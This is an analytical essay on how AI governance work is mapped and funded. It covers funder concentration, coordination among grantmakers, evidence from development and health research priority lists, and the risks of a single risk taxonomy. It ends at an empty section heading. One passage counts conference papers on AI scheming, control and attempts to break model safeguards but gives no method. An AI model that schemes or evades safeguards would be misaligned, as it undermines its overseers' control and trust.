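The argument for animal welfare depends even more on assumptions. Dickens supposes that AI which does what people want has an 80% chance of being good for animals. That leaves a 20% chance of a bad outcome, but the field gets much less than 20% as much money as AI safety. He also suggests that cost-effectiveness "maybe" rises in inverse proportion to spending. If AI safety counts as a problem of size 1 and animal welfare as one of size 0.2, and the field gets 5% as much money as AI safety (close to the upper limit given in the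 summary), an extra dollar for animals does 0.2 ÷ 0.05 = 4 times as much good as one for AI safety. The advantage disappears if the dollar for animals is only a quarter as likely to change the outcome, which can't be determined from a directory.

Dickens acknowledges that he had no background in policy, and that he chose to give strong recommendations that depend on particular beliefs rather than weak ones that everybody could accept. Funders who share those beliefs will find his reasoning useful. Others would do better to use his evidence on who is doing what and choose projects themselves.

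### Who pays for work on AI and society in Europe?

The European AI & Society Fund pools money from foundations and gives it to civil society groups, many of which work on digital rights, discrimination or social justice. The Fund produced *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023) to learn how to bring in more foundations. Its staff surveyed grantees and researched possible funders, and a researcher interviewed 11 European foundations that were not yet partners and a programme manager at the MacArthur Foundation in the United States. The review also used public information on 32 other organisations.

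The review is weakest on funding amounts. To save grantees work, the Fund let them report their income in any format, which made the data hard to compare. Answers were voluntary and confidential, because grantees feared that openness about money would hurt their chances of getting more. The survey did not cover groups that wanted to work on AI but had no grant from the Fund. The few exact figures include those for a recent EU call for projects on rights and values, which had €16 million for five priorities and a minimum grant of €75,000. Some grantees did not apply because of the paperwork.

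The grantees named 41 philanthropic funders, but a directory of all 41 would not have shown the risk in how much they depended on a few. Two thirds of grantees received money from at least one of the Fund's own partners. They relied heavily on the Open Society Foundations, Bosch and Luminate, especially for core funding, which pays for things like rent and permanent staff rather than a particular project. Several grantees were worried because some of these foundations were reviewing their strategies.

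Few foundations used the words "artificial intelligence" in their programmes. Most described their field as democracy, so a search for AI funders would have missed many likely partners. The interviews suggested that a foundation usually moves into this area only if it has a "champion", such as a trustee or programme manager who sees the connection with its existing work. Even a champion might not be enough, since one programme manager who wanted to fund work on AI, disinformation and extremism among young migrants did not expect to persuade the foundation's leaders.

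Groups in Germany had much better access to foundation money than those in Spain and Poland. The review also warned against assuming that funding would keep growing. American foundations had started AI programmes in two bursts, around 2017 and 2020, but hardly any new funders had appeared since. In 2021 the Fund had expected American support for work against algorithmic bias to keep increasing, but two years later its interviewee said the trend was already receding.

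Many of the foundations were wary of joining a pooled fund, but they wanted information and contact with others. The review recommended bringing them in gradually, through activities such as informal learning lunches.

In mid-2023, the European AI & Society Fund had 14 partners and supported 30 organisations. In 2025, according to its *Annual report 2025*, it had 17 partners and supported 60 organisations and 14 fellows. Its announcement *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* reports that the Fund raised €10 million in 18 months and has awarded €13.6 million since 2020. In it, a director at the Hewlett Foundation credits the Fund with helping the foundation understand AI trends and Europe's place in its own grantmaking, which is close to what the foundations interviewed in 2023 had asked for. The review may have helped the Fund grow, but ChatGPT probably did too, as the interviewees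 already said it was making their case easier.

### Where the money comes from now

Funding to reduce extreme risks from AI is on a different scale. The table gives rough estimates for AI safety as a whole, drawn from grant databases and funders' public statements. These estimates may count some money twice, because funders sometimes give through each other. Separate totals for governance would be more useful, but funders rarely publish them.

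| Funder | Granted in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Formerly Open Philanthropy; money mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Mostly advises large donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Money from Jaan Tallinn |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | Swiss nonprofit that also invests |
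| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Money from Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million | Open platform where individual "regrantors" choose projects |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $20 million | New fund with money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |
| BlueDot Impact | None | $4 million | Training organisation that began making grants in 2026 |

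Coefficient supplied about 74% of the 2025 total for these nine. If the forecasts are right, its share will fall to about 56% in 2026, even though its grants will more than double. The three largest funders account for about 90% in both years, so the field would still depend on a small group, though less on Coefficient alone.

There are fewer independent donors than funders. Tallinn pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and helped start Lightcone Commons, while Moskovitz provides much of Coefficient's money and also contributed to Lightcone Commons. A group with grants from three of these funders could still lose most of its income if one or two people changed their minds.

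Counting grants would also be misleading. Manifund made 234 grants in 2025 and Coefficient publicly listed 226, but the average grant was about $26,000 at Manifund and nearly $1.8 million at Coefficient.

The OpenAI Foundation's new spending on AI safety is put at $250 million, but this is an estimate, not a published budget. Its stated priorities include biosecurity, cybersecurity and the safety of AI models. A group that wants strict rules for AI companies might hesitate to apply to the foundation because its wealth depends on OpenAI. If the group accepted a grant, both its allies and its opponents would have reason to ask whether the money had softened its position.

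Some grantees publish figures that show how this concentration affects them. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, lists three grants from Coefficient in 2026 on its *Support us* page. They add up to about $26.1 million, three times the 2025 total. The AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans about AI and provides educational material to Congress, reported receiving about $2.3 million in charitable funding from the Survival and Flourishing Fund over 12 months, although the two grants it itemises add up to only about $1.6 million. It spent $1.12 million of its charitable money in 2025 and planned to spend $3.87 million in 2026. Such growth is hard to sustain if the main funder loses interest.

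Funders also have policy preferences. Tallinn's priorities include certification of data centres, speed limits for AI, liability laws and off-switches. People who want to work on those ideas have an obvious funder to apply to, but people with a good idea that appeals to none of the large donors may not find funding.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which began in 2017, gave grants of $5,000 to $200,000, mainly to individuals, independent researchers and new projects. It was tiny compared with Coefficient, but its closing matters more than its size suggests, because Coefficient finds most of its grants through its own research, and a newcomer unknown to its staff may be better off with a small fund that reads applications. Manifund and BlueDot can support some of these newcomers. The new Transformative AI Fund may also help, depending on how willing it is to fund people it doesn't know.

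Since 2020, the European AI & Society Fund has awarded less than a twentieth of what Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025 alone. This doesn't show that Europe's civil society groups are underfunded by the same proportion, because the Fund is only one of their sources and their work differs from that of AI safety organisations. But many of them try to influence the same laws, so a map of governance funding that covered only one community would leave out some of the groups involved.

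### Have any maps changed a decision?

In 2021 the European AI Fund, as it was then called, commissioned a study from Fieke Jansen, Julia Reinhardt and Susan Morgan. *How to fund public interest work around AI in Europe?* (2021) includes a map of what American and European foundations were funding. The three also consulted civil society groups and policy experts. When the Fund announced the study, it called the report a "crucial part" of its thinking.

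The European AI Fund's *Announcing our funding strategy for 2022* says the Fund based its new strategy on the study's recommendations. The Fund would keep supporting advocacy on the EU's AI Act, but fill gaps among its grantees and add organisations that could connect different groups. It would also start funding research, alternative visions of Europe's digital future, and scrutiny of Europe's investments in AI.

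This is good evidence that the study influenced a funder, but the Fund commissioned it while reviewing its strategy, so it was already prepared to change. The announcement also describes new priorities without naming any organisation that received or missed out on a grant because of the study.

There is little evidence about how useful the directories are. One reader of *Map of AI Safety v2* commented that the site's donation guide had led them to make a small donation to AI safety, but they weren't sure the map was useful. Another commenter pointed out that a critic of the AI safety movement had used the map in an article. A public list of organisations helps opponents as well as newcomers, and people who run small campaign groups may want to consider that before asking to be listed.

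None of the directories' makers reports a new organisation or a hiring plan that came from a map, and no funder seems to have said publicly that Dickens's review led to a grant. People may still have used these resources, since grantmakers often keep their reasons private and a programme officer could easily find an applicant on a map and never mention it. Funders could settle the question with little effort by recording in each grant write-up how they first came across the grantee.

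## Whether shared maps improve coordination

Coordination in AI governance can fail because people don't know what others are doing, don't know what others plan to do, or want different things. Two grantmakers who consult the same directory can still fund the same project next month if neither knows the other's plans.

Maps show current work better than they show plans. Someone who wants to draft a bill on extreme AI risk can use a directory to find the few groups that already draft such bills, and ask what they have tried. But most maps cover existing organisations, published documents and past grants. They can show plans only if people add what they are about to do, and many would rather not, since a funder may worry about raising an applicant's hopes or a campaigner about warning opponents.

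A shared map can show allies, such as the supporters of chip tracking, that their aims conflict. It cannot resolve that disagreement, because appearing on the same map gives none of them a reason to change their plans.

### Ten funders and one gap

Suppose ten funders see the same gap on a map. Filling it takes exactly one grant, and each funder independently has a 30% chance of making that grant. The chance that nobody does is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. The chance of exactly one grant is 10 × 0.3 × 0.7⁹, or about 12%. In the other 85% of cases, at least two funders pay for the same work. The table compares this with other situations.

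| Situation | No grant | One grant | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each funder has a 5% chance of acting | 59.9% | 31.5% | 8.6% |
| Each has a 10% chance | 34.9% | 38.7% | 26.4% |
| Each has a 30% chance | 2.8% | 12.1% | 85.1% |
| 30% chance, but funders decide in turn and announce their decisions | 2.8% | 97.2% | 0% |
| The same, but the last funder has an 80% chance if the other nine have declined | 0.8% | 99.2% | 0% |

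The 5% row could describe the time before the map came out, when few funders had noticed the gap. By drawing attention to the gap, the map makes it far more likely that somebody fills it, but also makes duplication about ten times as likely. Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad an unfilled gap is compared with a wasted grant. If a new law needs a test method by next year, a couple of redundant grants may be acceptable.

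Funders can't solve the problem just by making the grant less often. The chance that exactly one of them makes it is highest when each has a 10% chance of doing so, and even then it is below 40%.

Announcements work much better. If funders decide in turn and each holds back once another has committed, duplication disappears. The gap still goes unfilled 3% of the time, because the announcements don't make any funder more willing to fill it. Announcing refusals can help, since a funder who knows that nobody else will act may decide to fill the gap.

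The order of announcements matters, though. If all ten announce at the same moment, two or more will clash 85% of the time and need a rule for who goes ahead. If everyone in a clash withdraws, the gap stays empty in 88% of cases. A rule that the first to announce goes ahead would be enough.

Real funders are less independent than this. They read the same reports, follow the same fashions and would share any errors in a common map. Suppose a topic is fashionable half the time, and each funder has a 50% chance of acting when it is and a 10% chance when it isn't. Each funder's average chance is still 30%, but now no one fills the gap about 17% of the time. A second grant also isn't always wasteful, because two teams can check each other's results.

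The example also assumes that all ten funders want the gap filled. A funder that thinks the work is harmful would learn from an announcement what to oppose.

### Gap maps in international development

Development organisations have used maps to guide research for longer than AI funders have. A team making an evidence gap map sets the map's scope, searches systematically for studies, and has two people screen and code each one. *The strategic use of evidence and gap maps to build evidence architecture* (White, 2021) describes nine mapping projects and what their commissioners did with the results. White was then chief executive of the Campbell Collaboration, which produces such maps.

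The maps did help people find out what others had done. A team working for a British youth violence prevention centre expected to find 400 to 600 studies and found more than 2,000.

There is also some evidence that the maps influenced funding. White lists four of the nine projects as informing decisions about which new studies to fund. IMMANA, a research programme on agriculture and nutrition, required applicants to justify their proposals by referring to a map of existing studies. A centre on homelessness found that only 21 of the 264 studies on its first map were reviews, and commissioned reviews on three priority topics. The foundation Porticus compared its child protection grants with the evidence, then commissioned an evaluation in Africa of a programme whose evidence all came from the United States.

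The longest chain of decisions began when CEDIL, a research programme funded by British aid, mapped the existing maps in international development. It found 73, none of them on transport. After consulting the government's aid department, it chose transport, disability and access to justice as topics for new maps. The department then paid for three rapid reviews of the studies on the disability map, and the charity Sightsavers used the map and reviews to shape its projects. But the department was about to host an international summit on disability and was launching two disability funds, so it might have paid for similar research without the map.

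White's other examples have the same weakness, because every commissioner had a use in mind before the work began. The paper doesn't compare these organisations with similar ones that had no map, and a collection of success stories can't show how many maps went unused. White calls maps "a proven way of getting evidence into use", which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports. He also warns researchers, however, that supplying a map won't ensure that anyone uses it.

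3ie staff report in Devex's *3 ways of creating impactful research* that they followed over 170 stories of evidence use from 102 studies between 2015 and 2020. These stories covered all kinds of research that 3ie supported, including programme evaluations, so the total doesn't show how many of the uses resulted from a map. 3ie no longer gives open access to its gap map platform, and maps that funders elsewhere rely on may not stay open either.

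### Do funders follow published priorities?

Health research allows a more direct test of whether shared maps improve coordination. The James Lind Alliance supports partnerships in which patients, carers and clinicians agree on ranked lists of questions for researchers. By 2020 it had supported more than 100 of them, mostly in Britain. Unlike a gap map, a priority list shows funders which topics deserve more work, but it usually doesn't record who intends to do that work.

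Bish, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Does Current United Kingdom Childhood Cancer Research Address the James Lind Alliance...*, matched 452 studies, worth nearly £113 million from 30 funders, to a list of 23 priorities. A second researcher coded a random 20% of the studies and agreed with the first 88% of the time. Five priorities had no studies, including the children's own first choice, making hospital a better experience. Studies worth £94.2 million, or 83% of the funding, aimed at least partly to find more effective and kinder treatments.

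These figures show a mismatch, but they don't show that funders ignored the list. The figures cover grants from January 2020 onwards, and the partnership launched its first survey that year, so some grants must predate the list. Bish and colleagues have no earlier period for comparison. Money is also an imperfect measure, since a study of hospital food costs much less than a drug trial.

The list was also worded so broadly that it gave funders little reason to change what they support. Its priority on treatments covers most cancer research, and all 452 studies matched at least part of the list.

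The partnership also met with 16 funders, most of whom believed their organisations were already paying for the right things. Bish and colleagues wonder whether these funders assumed that someone else was covering the remaining priorities. If so, each funder was less likely to act because the others existed, which is the opposite of the problem the ten funders had in the example.

Other comparisons found similarly weak matches. *Assessing the extent to which current clinical research is consistent with patient priorities* reports that only 21.4% of 70 funded studies on kidney dialysis addressed any of patients' top ten priorities. *Mapping the gap* reports that 24% of emergency care research in South Africa's Western Cape addressed the priorities that local experts had agreed on. Without earlier figures, nobody can tell whether the priority lists affected these shares.

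Palliative care comes closer to having a before-and-after record. The British end-of-life charity Marie Curie (2017) mapped research from 2014 against 83 questions that a partnership identified in 2015. Crooks and Best (2023), in *Addressing the Palliative and End of Life Care Research Priorities of Patients*, then mapped grants from 2015 to 2022 against the top 11. Bish and colleagues report that these priorities had received some money by then, but that the top one, care outside working hours, ranked only ninth for direct funding.

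At least two funders responded to a map of palliative care research. *Palliative and End of Life Care Research, Marie Curie and NIHR portfolio* (Thomas and Lakin, 2023) reports that Marie Curie and the National Institute for Health and Care Research, a public funder, issued further calls for research after an analysis of their own grants. Even so, palliative care's share of British health research funding hardly changed. It was 0.21% in data for 2018 and 0.23% in 2022, although the two figures may use slightly different definitions.

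*Setting research priorities for palliative and end-of-life care* (Hudson, Ashcroft and colleagues, 2026) found 464 reviews related to the 83 questions from 2015. None of the questions had a full answer, and 20 had a partial one. The low counts reflect a strict standard. A question counted as answered only if an existing review addressed every aspect of it, which few reviews could do for a question about the "best ways" to provide care.

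*What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships* (Staley, Crowe and colleagues, 2020) helps explain why lists have so little effect. It draws on interviews with 20 people who between them knew 25 partnerships. Researchers tended to use a list to strengthen the case for a study they had already planned. The interviewers heard of nobody who had changed their plans to fit a priority, or dropped a topic because it wasn't on a list. Some funders tried to follow the lists but received few good applications, and one call was so badly worded that no one could write a proposal for it.

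The interviews do include a success. Parkinson's UK, Marie Curie and other charities compared their priorities, found that the management of incontinence appeared on several of their lists, and worked together on a joint call for research. However, the sample was small, and most of the interviewees had led a partnership. Only three were researchers who had worked with a list, and one came from a public funder.

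Disagreement about aims was harder to overcome. Clinicians dispute the origin and treatment of chronic Lyme disease, and the patient organisation behind a list of research priorities for the disease couldn't recruit any clinical researchers to the steering group. Seven years later, no British research had addressed the priorities. In Zambia, 24 people interviewed for *Evaluating health research priority-setting in low-income countries* felt strongly that foreign donors' priorities displaced domestic ones. A clearer list of national needs wouldn't give Zambian researchers control of the donors' money.

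The most successful list came from people who could do the research themselves. In 2015 a network of British and Irish specialists in children's emergency medicine asked its members for research questions and published its priorities. According to *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland*, multi-hospital studies have since addressed most of them. But the members may have chosen questions they already wanted to study, in which case the list partly recorded their plans. That would make it weaker evidence that lists change behaviour, but more useful for coordination.

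The COVID-19 pandemic showed that funders who share priorities can still coordinate poorly if they don't share plans. The World Health Organization and a network of funders published a research roadmap in 2020, with input from more than 400 experts. *Living mapping review of global research funding for high-risk pathogens* says the roadmap influenced where resources went. Yet *A protocol for a living mapping review of global research funding* reports that funding was poorly coordinated, leaving many studies too small to give useful answers.

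In April 2020, two groups of funders launched a tracker of COVID-19 research projects. *Funding and COVID-19 research in Africa* reports that it held 17,955 projects from 345 funders by July 2022. It exposed a large imbalance early on, when only 4.5% of 1,858 projects involved an African country. But it recorded only projects that already had funding, so a funder couldn't use it to find out that another was about to pay for the same trial. The rush of the pandemic probably caused some of the duplication too, and AI governance funders usually have more time.

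### Adopting a common agenda

Organisations that share a map can still act alone. "Collective impact" initiatives require more commitment, because organisations from different sectors adopt a common agenda and shared measures of progress, and usually have dedicated staff to coordinate the work.

ORS Impact and Spark Policy Institute's *When Collective Impact Has an Impact* examined 25 collective impact initiatives in the United States and Canada and included visits to eight of them. The Collective Impact Forum, which supports people who use the approach, commissioned the study. Its one-page summary, *When is collective impact most impactful*, reports that the approach "undoubtedly contributed" to the desired change in the population at all eight sites visited.

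"Undoubtedly" is too strong, because all 25 places had used collective impact and the study can't show what would have happened without it. Hundreds of people also put their initiatives forward as candidates for the study (ORS Impact and Spark Policy Institute, 2018), and those with good results to report were probably more willing to volunteer.

Riehl, Henig and colleagues (2019) were more cautious in *Building Impact*. They studied eight education initiatives through more than 290 interviews and observations between 2015 and 2017, and concluded that the initiatives "show promise". Their earlier work had found broadly similar collaborations in 58 of the 100 largest American cities, and the Wallace Foundation's *Building Impact Executive Summary* (2023) notes that many places had more than one. Collaborations in the same place may therefore need to coordinate with each other.

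The members of these initiatives had already agreed to work towards a common goal, so their experience is a poor guide to whether a common agenda could unite people who disagree about slowing AI progress.

### How the AI governance maps compare

The table compares the six kinds of AI governance map, using the best-documented examples of each.

| What the map sorts | Main purpose | Upkeep | Checks on reliability | Evidence of use |
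|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activities | Introducing the kinds of work and showing who acts next | One-off posts from 2022 | One reader's crosswalk, which had to split five of the 17 activities | Readers' comments |
| Research questions | Choosing what to study | Separate papers from 2018, 2023 and 2024 | Expert focus groups for the technical grid, but no trial of independent sorting | Dafoe's agenda as course reading |
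| Goals and theories of change | Comparing plans and finding disagreements | One survey from 2022, soon outdated | 107 responses, or 47% of those invited | Reading lists of two training programmes |
| Policy instruments | Choosing tools and comparing countries | Users want constant updates, but no funder has been named | A detailed codebook for the twenty-jurisdiction study, with one apparent slip | Feedback from one forum on draft tools |
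| Coverage of laws and policies | Finding thinly covered risks and sectors | AGORA's staff collect new documents | Agreement of 0.83 between human annotators, but only spot-checks of the language model | Further research |
| Organisations and funding | Finding colleagues, employers and grants | Paid staff and a schedule at AISafety.com, but not at most others | Manual review and public corrections | One European funder's strategy and one reader's small donation |

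The best evidence that a map was used comes from the European AI Fund. Like the commissioners in White's examples, the fund already had a use in mind for its study. Before choosing categories, a map-maker who wants to influence grants should therefore find a funder with a decision to make.

None of these maps lists the grants funders are considering. The estimates of AI safety spending for 2026 come closest, but they give totals by funder, not by topic. A shared list of topics under consideration, with a date for each decision, would do more to prevent duplication than another directory. Funders could leave out applicants' names to avoid some of the awkwardness of announcing plans.

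### What a fair test would look like

*How can we improve priority-setting for investments in health research*, a case study of tuberculosis, calls for evaluations of whether priority-setting exercises change what funders support. A test in AI governance could compare grants before and after a map's release, both in topics the map listed as gaps and in similar topics it didn't.

Comparing flagged topics with unflagged ones is essential because the whole field is growing. Suppose flagged topics received 20 grants in the two years before the map and 50 in the two years after. Growth in the field could explain this increase, since Coefficient's spending on AI safety may grow by the same factor of 2.5 in a single year. If unflagged topics also rose from 20 grants to 50, the map had no visible effect. If they rose from 20 to 40, the estimated effect is (50 − 20) − (40 − 20) = 10 grants.

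Even that estimate could be too high. If both groups would have reached 45 grants without the map, and the map led funders to move five from one group to the other, the calculation would still give ten, even though none of the grants was new. Evaluators should therefore also check whether funders took grants away from other topics.

They also need several years of earlier data, because a topic may look neglected after one quiet year and recover without help. The bigger difficulty is that map-makers tend to flag topics that experts are already discussing, and those discussions could attract funders by themselves. A map-maker who had found 40 comparable gaps could solve this by publishing all of them but highlighting 20 chosen at random. Sending the map to a random subset of funders would work less well, because a few large funders provide most of the money.

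Two people who don't know which topics the map highlighted should classify the grants independently. They should judge what each grant pays for, not the label on the application, since some of Staley and colleagues' interviewees worried that researchers would present a favourite idea as fitting a broad priority. Funders should also record applications and refusals, because a topic with no applicants needs a different remedy from one whose applicants are repeatedly refused.

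Evaluators should report how many gaps received no grant, one grant, or several, as in the ten-funder example, because 20 grants could fill 20 gaps or all go to the same one. If funders also wrote down their plans before the map came out, evaluators could check which grants the funders would have made anyway. The 2025 grants of Coefficient and Manifund alone would be enough for a first attempt if the topics were fairly broad.

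## The risks of a single taxonomy

A test like this would require funders and evaluators to mean the same things by their categories. If one funder files a project on auditing under "governance" and another files a similar project under "evaluations", nobody can add up the grants without reading each one. This is one reason people ask for a single taxonomy for the whole field.

### The case for one standard

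Shared categories let people combine data from different sources. Hung and colleagues could compare experts' ratings with the coverage of federal documents because both used MIT's list of 24 risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative uses a shared structure to connect its data on risks, incidents, mitigations and governance documents in a prototype called the AI Risk Navigator.

Organisations also lose time when taxonomies are incompatible. Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues (2025) observe in *AI Risk Atlas* that people who have already sorted their assets under one taxonomy may find it hard to adopt another. A large company can pay staff to translate between taxonomies, but a start-up with ten employees may have to describe the same risk in three ways for three customers.

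The number of AI risk frameworks is a rough measure of the problem. The table uses figures from the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), which describes four versions of a database of risks taken from published frameworks.

| Version | Date | Frameworks added | Running total | Risk categories added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2024 | 43 | 43 | About 770 |
| 2 | December 2024 | 13 | 56 | About 300 |
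| 3 | April 2025 | 9 | 65 | About 600 |
| 4 | December 2025 | 9 | 74 | About 200 |

The number of frameworks rose by 72% in sixteen months. Part of this growth came from the team catching up on older work, since five of the nine frameworks added in December 2025 were published in 2023 or 2024. Even so, translating directly between every pair of 74 frameworks would take 74 × 73 ÷ 2 = 2,701 tables, while mapping each one to a common scheme would take only 74.

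A common standard can be useful even if it is untidy. Governments compare causes of death using the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), although its tenth edition follows at least four overlapping principles. According to *How things (actor-net)work*, many of its entries are compromises between conflicting schemes. People in AI governance could likewise adopt a standard before they agree on a theory.

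### How categories direct attention and money

A standard can also leave things out. According to *How things (actor-net)work*, the ICD is meant to include only statistically significant diseases. If a rare disease has no code of its own, doctors have to record it under a broader heading, so the statistics can't show whether it is becoming more common. A similar rule for AI risks might exclude those from interactions between AI agents, because few documents mention them.

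Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star argue in *Sorting Things Out* (1999) that each category "valorizes some point of view and silences another" (quoted in Morville's notes on the book). They consider this inescapable and not inherently bad, but call it an ethical choice and therefore dangerous.

One of their examples is the Nursing Interventions Classification, a list of 336 interventions that nursing researchers at the University of Iowa drew up and tested through surveys and focus groups. American hospitals have commonly included nursing in the charge for a room, so their accounts show little of what nurses do. A hospital can cut nursing staff without its records showing any loss of service. Once an intervention such as "cough enhancement" has a name and a definition, nurses can record it, researchers can study whether it helps patients, and hospitals can argue that insurers should pay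 for it.

Work without a name gets none of these benefits. The Iowa list includes humour and giving patients hope, but these are much harder to record as separate units than stopping a nosebleed. If managers set staffing levels by counting recorded interventions, a nurse who spends twenty minutes calming a patient may look idle. The records bring nurses recognition, but they also reduce nurses' discretion somewhat by making it easier for managers to control how they work.

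If an AI governance funder organised its calls for proposals around the mitigation taxonomy by Saeri and colleagues, someone planning a national AI institute would have to apply under a heading that didn't fit. Applicants could relabel their work to match the headings, but then the number of grants in each category would be a less accurate measure of what the funder was paying for.

Fixed categories also handle change badly. In the book's chapter on tuberculosis, which Davies (2001) summarises, Bowker and Star argue that a classification that ignores the passage of time cannot achieve standardisation without "leakage". Similarly, a safety institute that takes up enforcement would no longer fit its original category.

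Whoever maintains a standard decides when to add or split a category. The MIT AI Risk Repository accepts suggestions through a public form, but its team decides which to adopt. Even if the team uses this power in good faith, a risk missing from its list would also be missing from everything built on the list.

### When maps share a blind spot

Suppose any one taxonomy has a 30% chance of missing an important area. If three people build taxonomies independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3³, or about 3%. If one person builds a taxonomy and the other two copy it, the chance is still 30%, and readers may take the agreement as confirmation.

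The 0.3 is only an illustration, but real frameworks also have large omissions. MIT CSAIL, a computer science laboratory, reports that even the most thorough framework in a review of AI risk frameworks left out about 30% of the risks found across all of them. That figure counts all risks equally, and frameworks may omit important ones less often.

Most map-makers copy some things and check others. Suppose each of the two later map-makers has a chance *c* of copying the first map's treatment of an area and otherwise investigates it independently. The chance that all three maps miss the area is then 0.3 × (*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.3)².

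| Chance of copying | Chance that all three maps miss the area |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.7% |
| 20% | 5.8% |
| 50% | 12.7% |
| 80% | 22.2% |
| 100% | 30.0% |

If the chance of copying is 50%, it would take seven maps to do better than three independent ones. A new map is therefore worth much less if its maker starts from someone else's list.

Independent maps have a drawback too, besides the extra work. If each map has a 10% chance of wrongly showing a well-covered area as a gap, the chance that at least one of three does so is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. A funder who acts on every gap shown on any map will waste more money as the number of maps grows. It would be better to check each gap before funding work on it.

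People can also share data without sharing categories. CSET notes that MIT's risk categories complement AGORA's own thematic taxonomy, so researchers can sort the same documents in two ways and compare the results. This protects against a category that one taxonomy lacks, but researchers would still miss relevant documents that AGORA doesn't contain, such as a general banking law.

### Would one scheme unite safety and ethics?

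The divide between AI safety and AI ethics is a good test of what a common taxonomy could do. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* measures the divide using co-authorship on 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025. Chains of up to five co-authorships connect 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the safety and ethics labels are assigned at random. With chains of up to seven, safety-ethics pairs are one percentage point less likely to be connected than pairs within a community, a difference that isn't statistically significant.

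The study also warns that the links between the communities are fragile, because 88.1% of the shortest paths between them run through 5% of authors. But the figure was still 86.4% when the researchers shuffled the labels, so most of this concentration seems to come simply from a few people having many co-authors.

These results depend on how the study sorted people. It used 114 keywords for safety and 102 for ethics, and it counted "AI transparency" towards safety although transparency is a traditional concern of AI ethics. Of the authors with at least two papers, 51% matched keywords from both lists. According to the study, a different taxonomy could change its numbers, and the change could be large because so many authors matched both lists.

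*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* examines how 3,555 AI ethics and safety papers discuss each other's field. It finds that 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never refer to the other field, and it classes 95.4% of all papers as "disengaged". Only 59 papers try to bridge the two fields, while 32 confront the other side. A language model scored the papers, and human reviewers agreed with it only moderately until they had read its reasons and revised some of their own scores. Many papers also have no reason to discuss the other field. For example, a paper that improves a method for removing private data from a model may only need to describe the method.

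The best argument for a common scheme is that the fields work on many of the same problems. The study finds that researchers in both fields doubt whether popular benchmarks measure what they are meant to, and develop ways to explain a model's decisions. Putting this work under one heading would help researchers find each other. It could also reveal conflicts between safeguards, such as when methods for reducing toxic language end up biased against marginalised groups.

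A single taxonomy requires someone to define its headings. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, argues that the growing dominance of "AI safety" pushes aside harms that people already suffer, especially harms to Black communities. The study used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, slightly more than ethics papers. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. None of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities.

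Some of this contrast follows from the definitions. Silva gave the models a narrow definition of safety, centred on misalignment, misuse and catastrophe, and told them to place most work on social bias under ethics. Silva therefore also recorded each paper's vocabulary separately from its class. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three described racial harm in the language of safety. Even papers showing that toxicity filters harm speakers of African American English presented this as an ethics problem, although the filters are safety measures.

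The evidence that safety research has crowded out ethics is weaker. The number of ethics papers almost quadrupled over the same period, and their share of all papers stayed at roughly 5–7%. Ethics research might have grown faster without the competition, but the study can't show that. The safety label hasn't led to much research on catastrophic risks either. Only 28 safety papers were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risks, while nearly three quarters were about interpretability, alignment training or attempts to break models' safeguards.

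Definitions probably matter more in company policy than in conference papers. Silva reports that most leading developers' safety frameworks have no threshold for discriminatory harm, with NVIDIA's and Cohere's among the exceptions. If the field adopted the categories in the frameworks without one, a company could meet the standard without testing for discrimination. A broader scheme, like the *International AI Safety Report*'s division into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, would better accommodate both sides. A single taxonomy could therefore bridge the divide or favour one side, depending on who writes the definitions.

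Even a fair taxonomy wouldn't settle which risks matter. *Who Sees the Risk?* (Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to assess three AI systems from the viewpoints of different people, using IBM's list of risks throughout. The simulated viewpoints disagreed about 20 of 30 risks for a fraud detector, 14 of 25 for a self-driving vehicle and 10 of 47 for a medical assistant. The method counted a disagreement if any two of the eight or nine viewpoints differed, and simulated viewpoints are weak evidence about real people. But the result illustrates how patients and surgeons can use the same word for a risk and still disagree about whether it applies.

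### Maps that show who is on which side

A company fighting a bill could use a public map of actors and alliances to see which small groups support the bill and who funds them. Rethink Priorities had concerns about sharing its survey results and restricted access to them.

A taxonomy can also deepen existing divisions. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* describes stereotypes that persist because the AI safety and AI ethics fields avoid each other, such as the belief that safety researchers all put the far future first, or that ethics researchers deny what AI can do. A taxonomy that places everyone in one of two camps would reinforce these stereotypes and hide the people who work in both. An organisation that has been publicly labelled may also find it awkward to cooperate with the other camp, even on an issue where they agree.

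The usual reply is that openness allows correction, which is convincing for facts such as an organisation's budget or legal status, because errors are easy to prove and the organisation has a reason to report them. Secrecy also does little to stop a well-funded opponent, who can pay someone to compile a private list. Newcomers and small charities would lose more than such an opponent from having no public map.

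Mistakes in labels and informal ties are harder to correct. A campaigner wrongly listed as a company's ally can deny it, but readers may have no way to check the denial. Publishing a sensitive fact, such as a civil servant's private support for a treaty, can't be undone. Map-makers could avoid much of this harm by listing only public positions, with a date and a source for each, and by asking individuals before including them.

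### Cooperating without a single scheme

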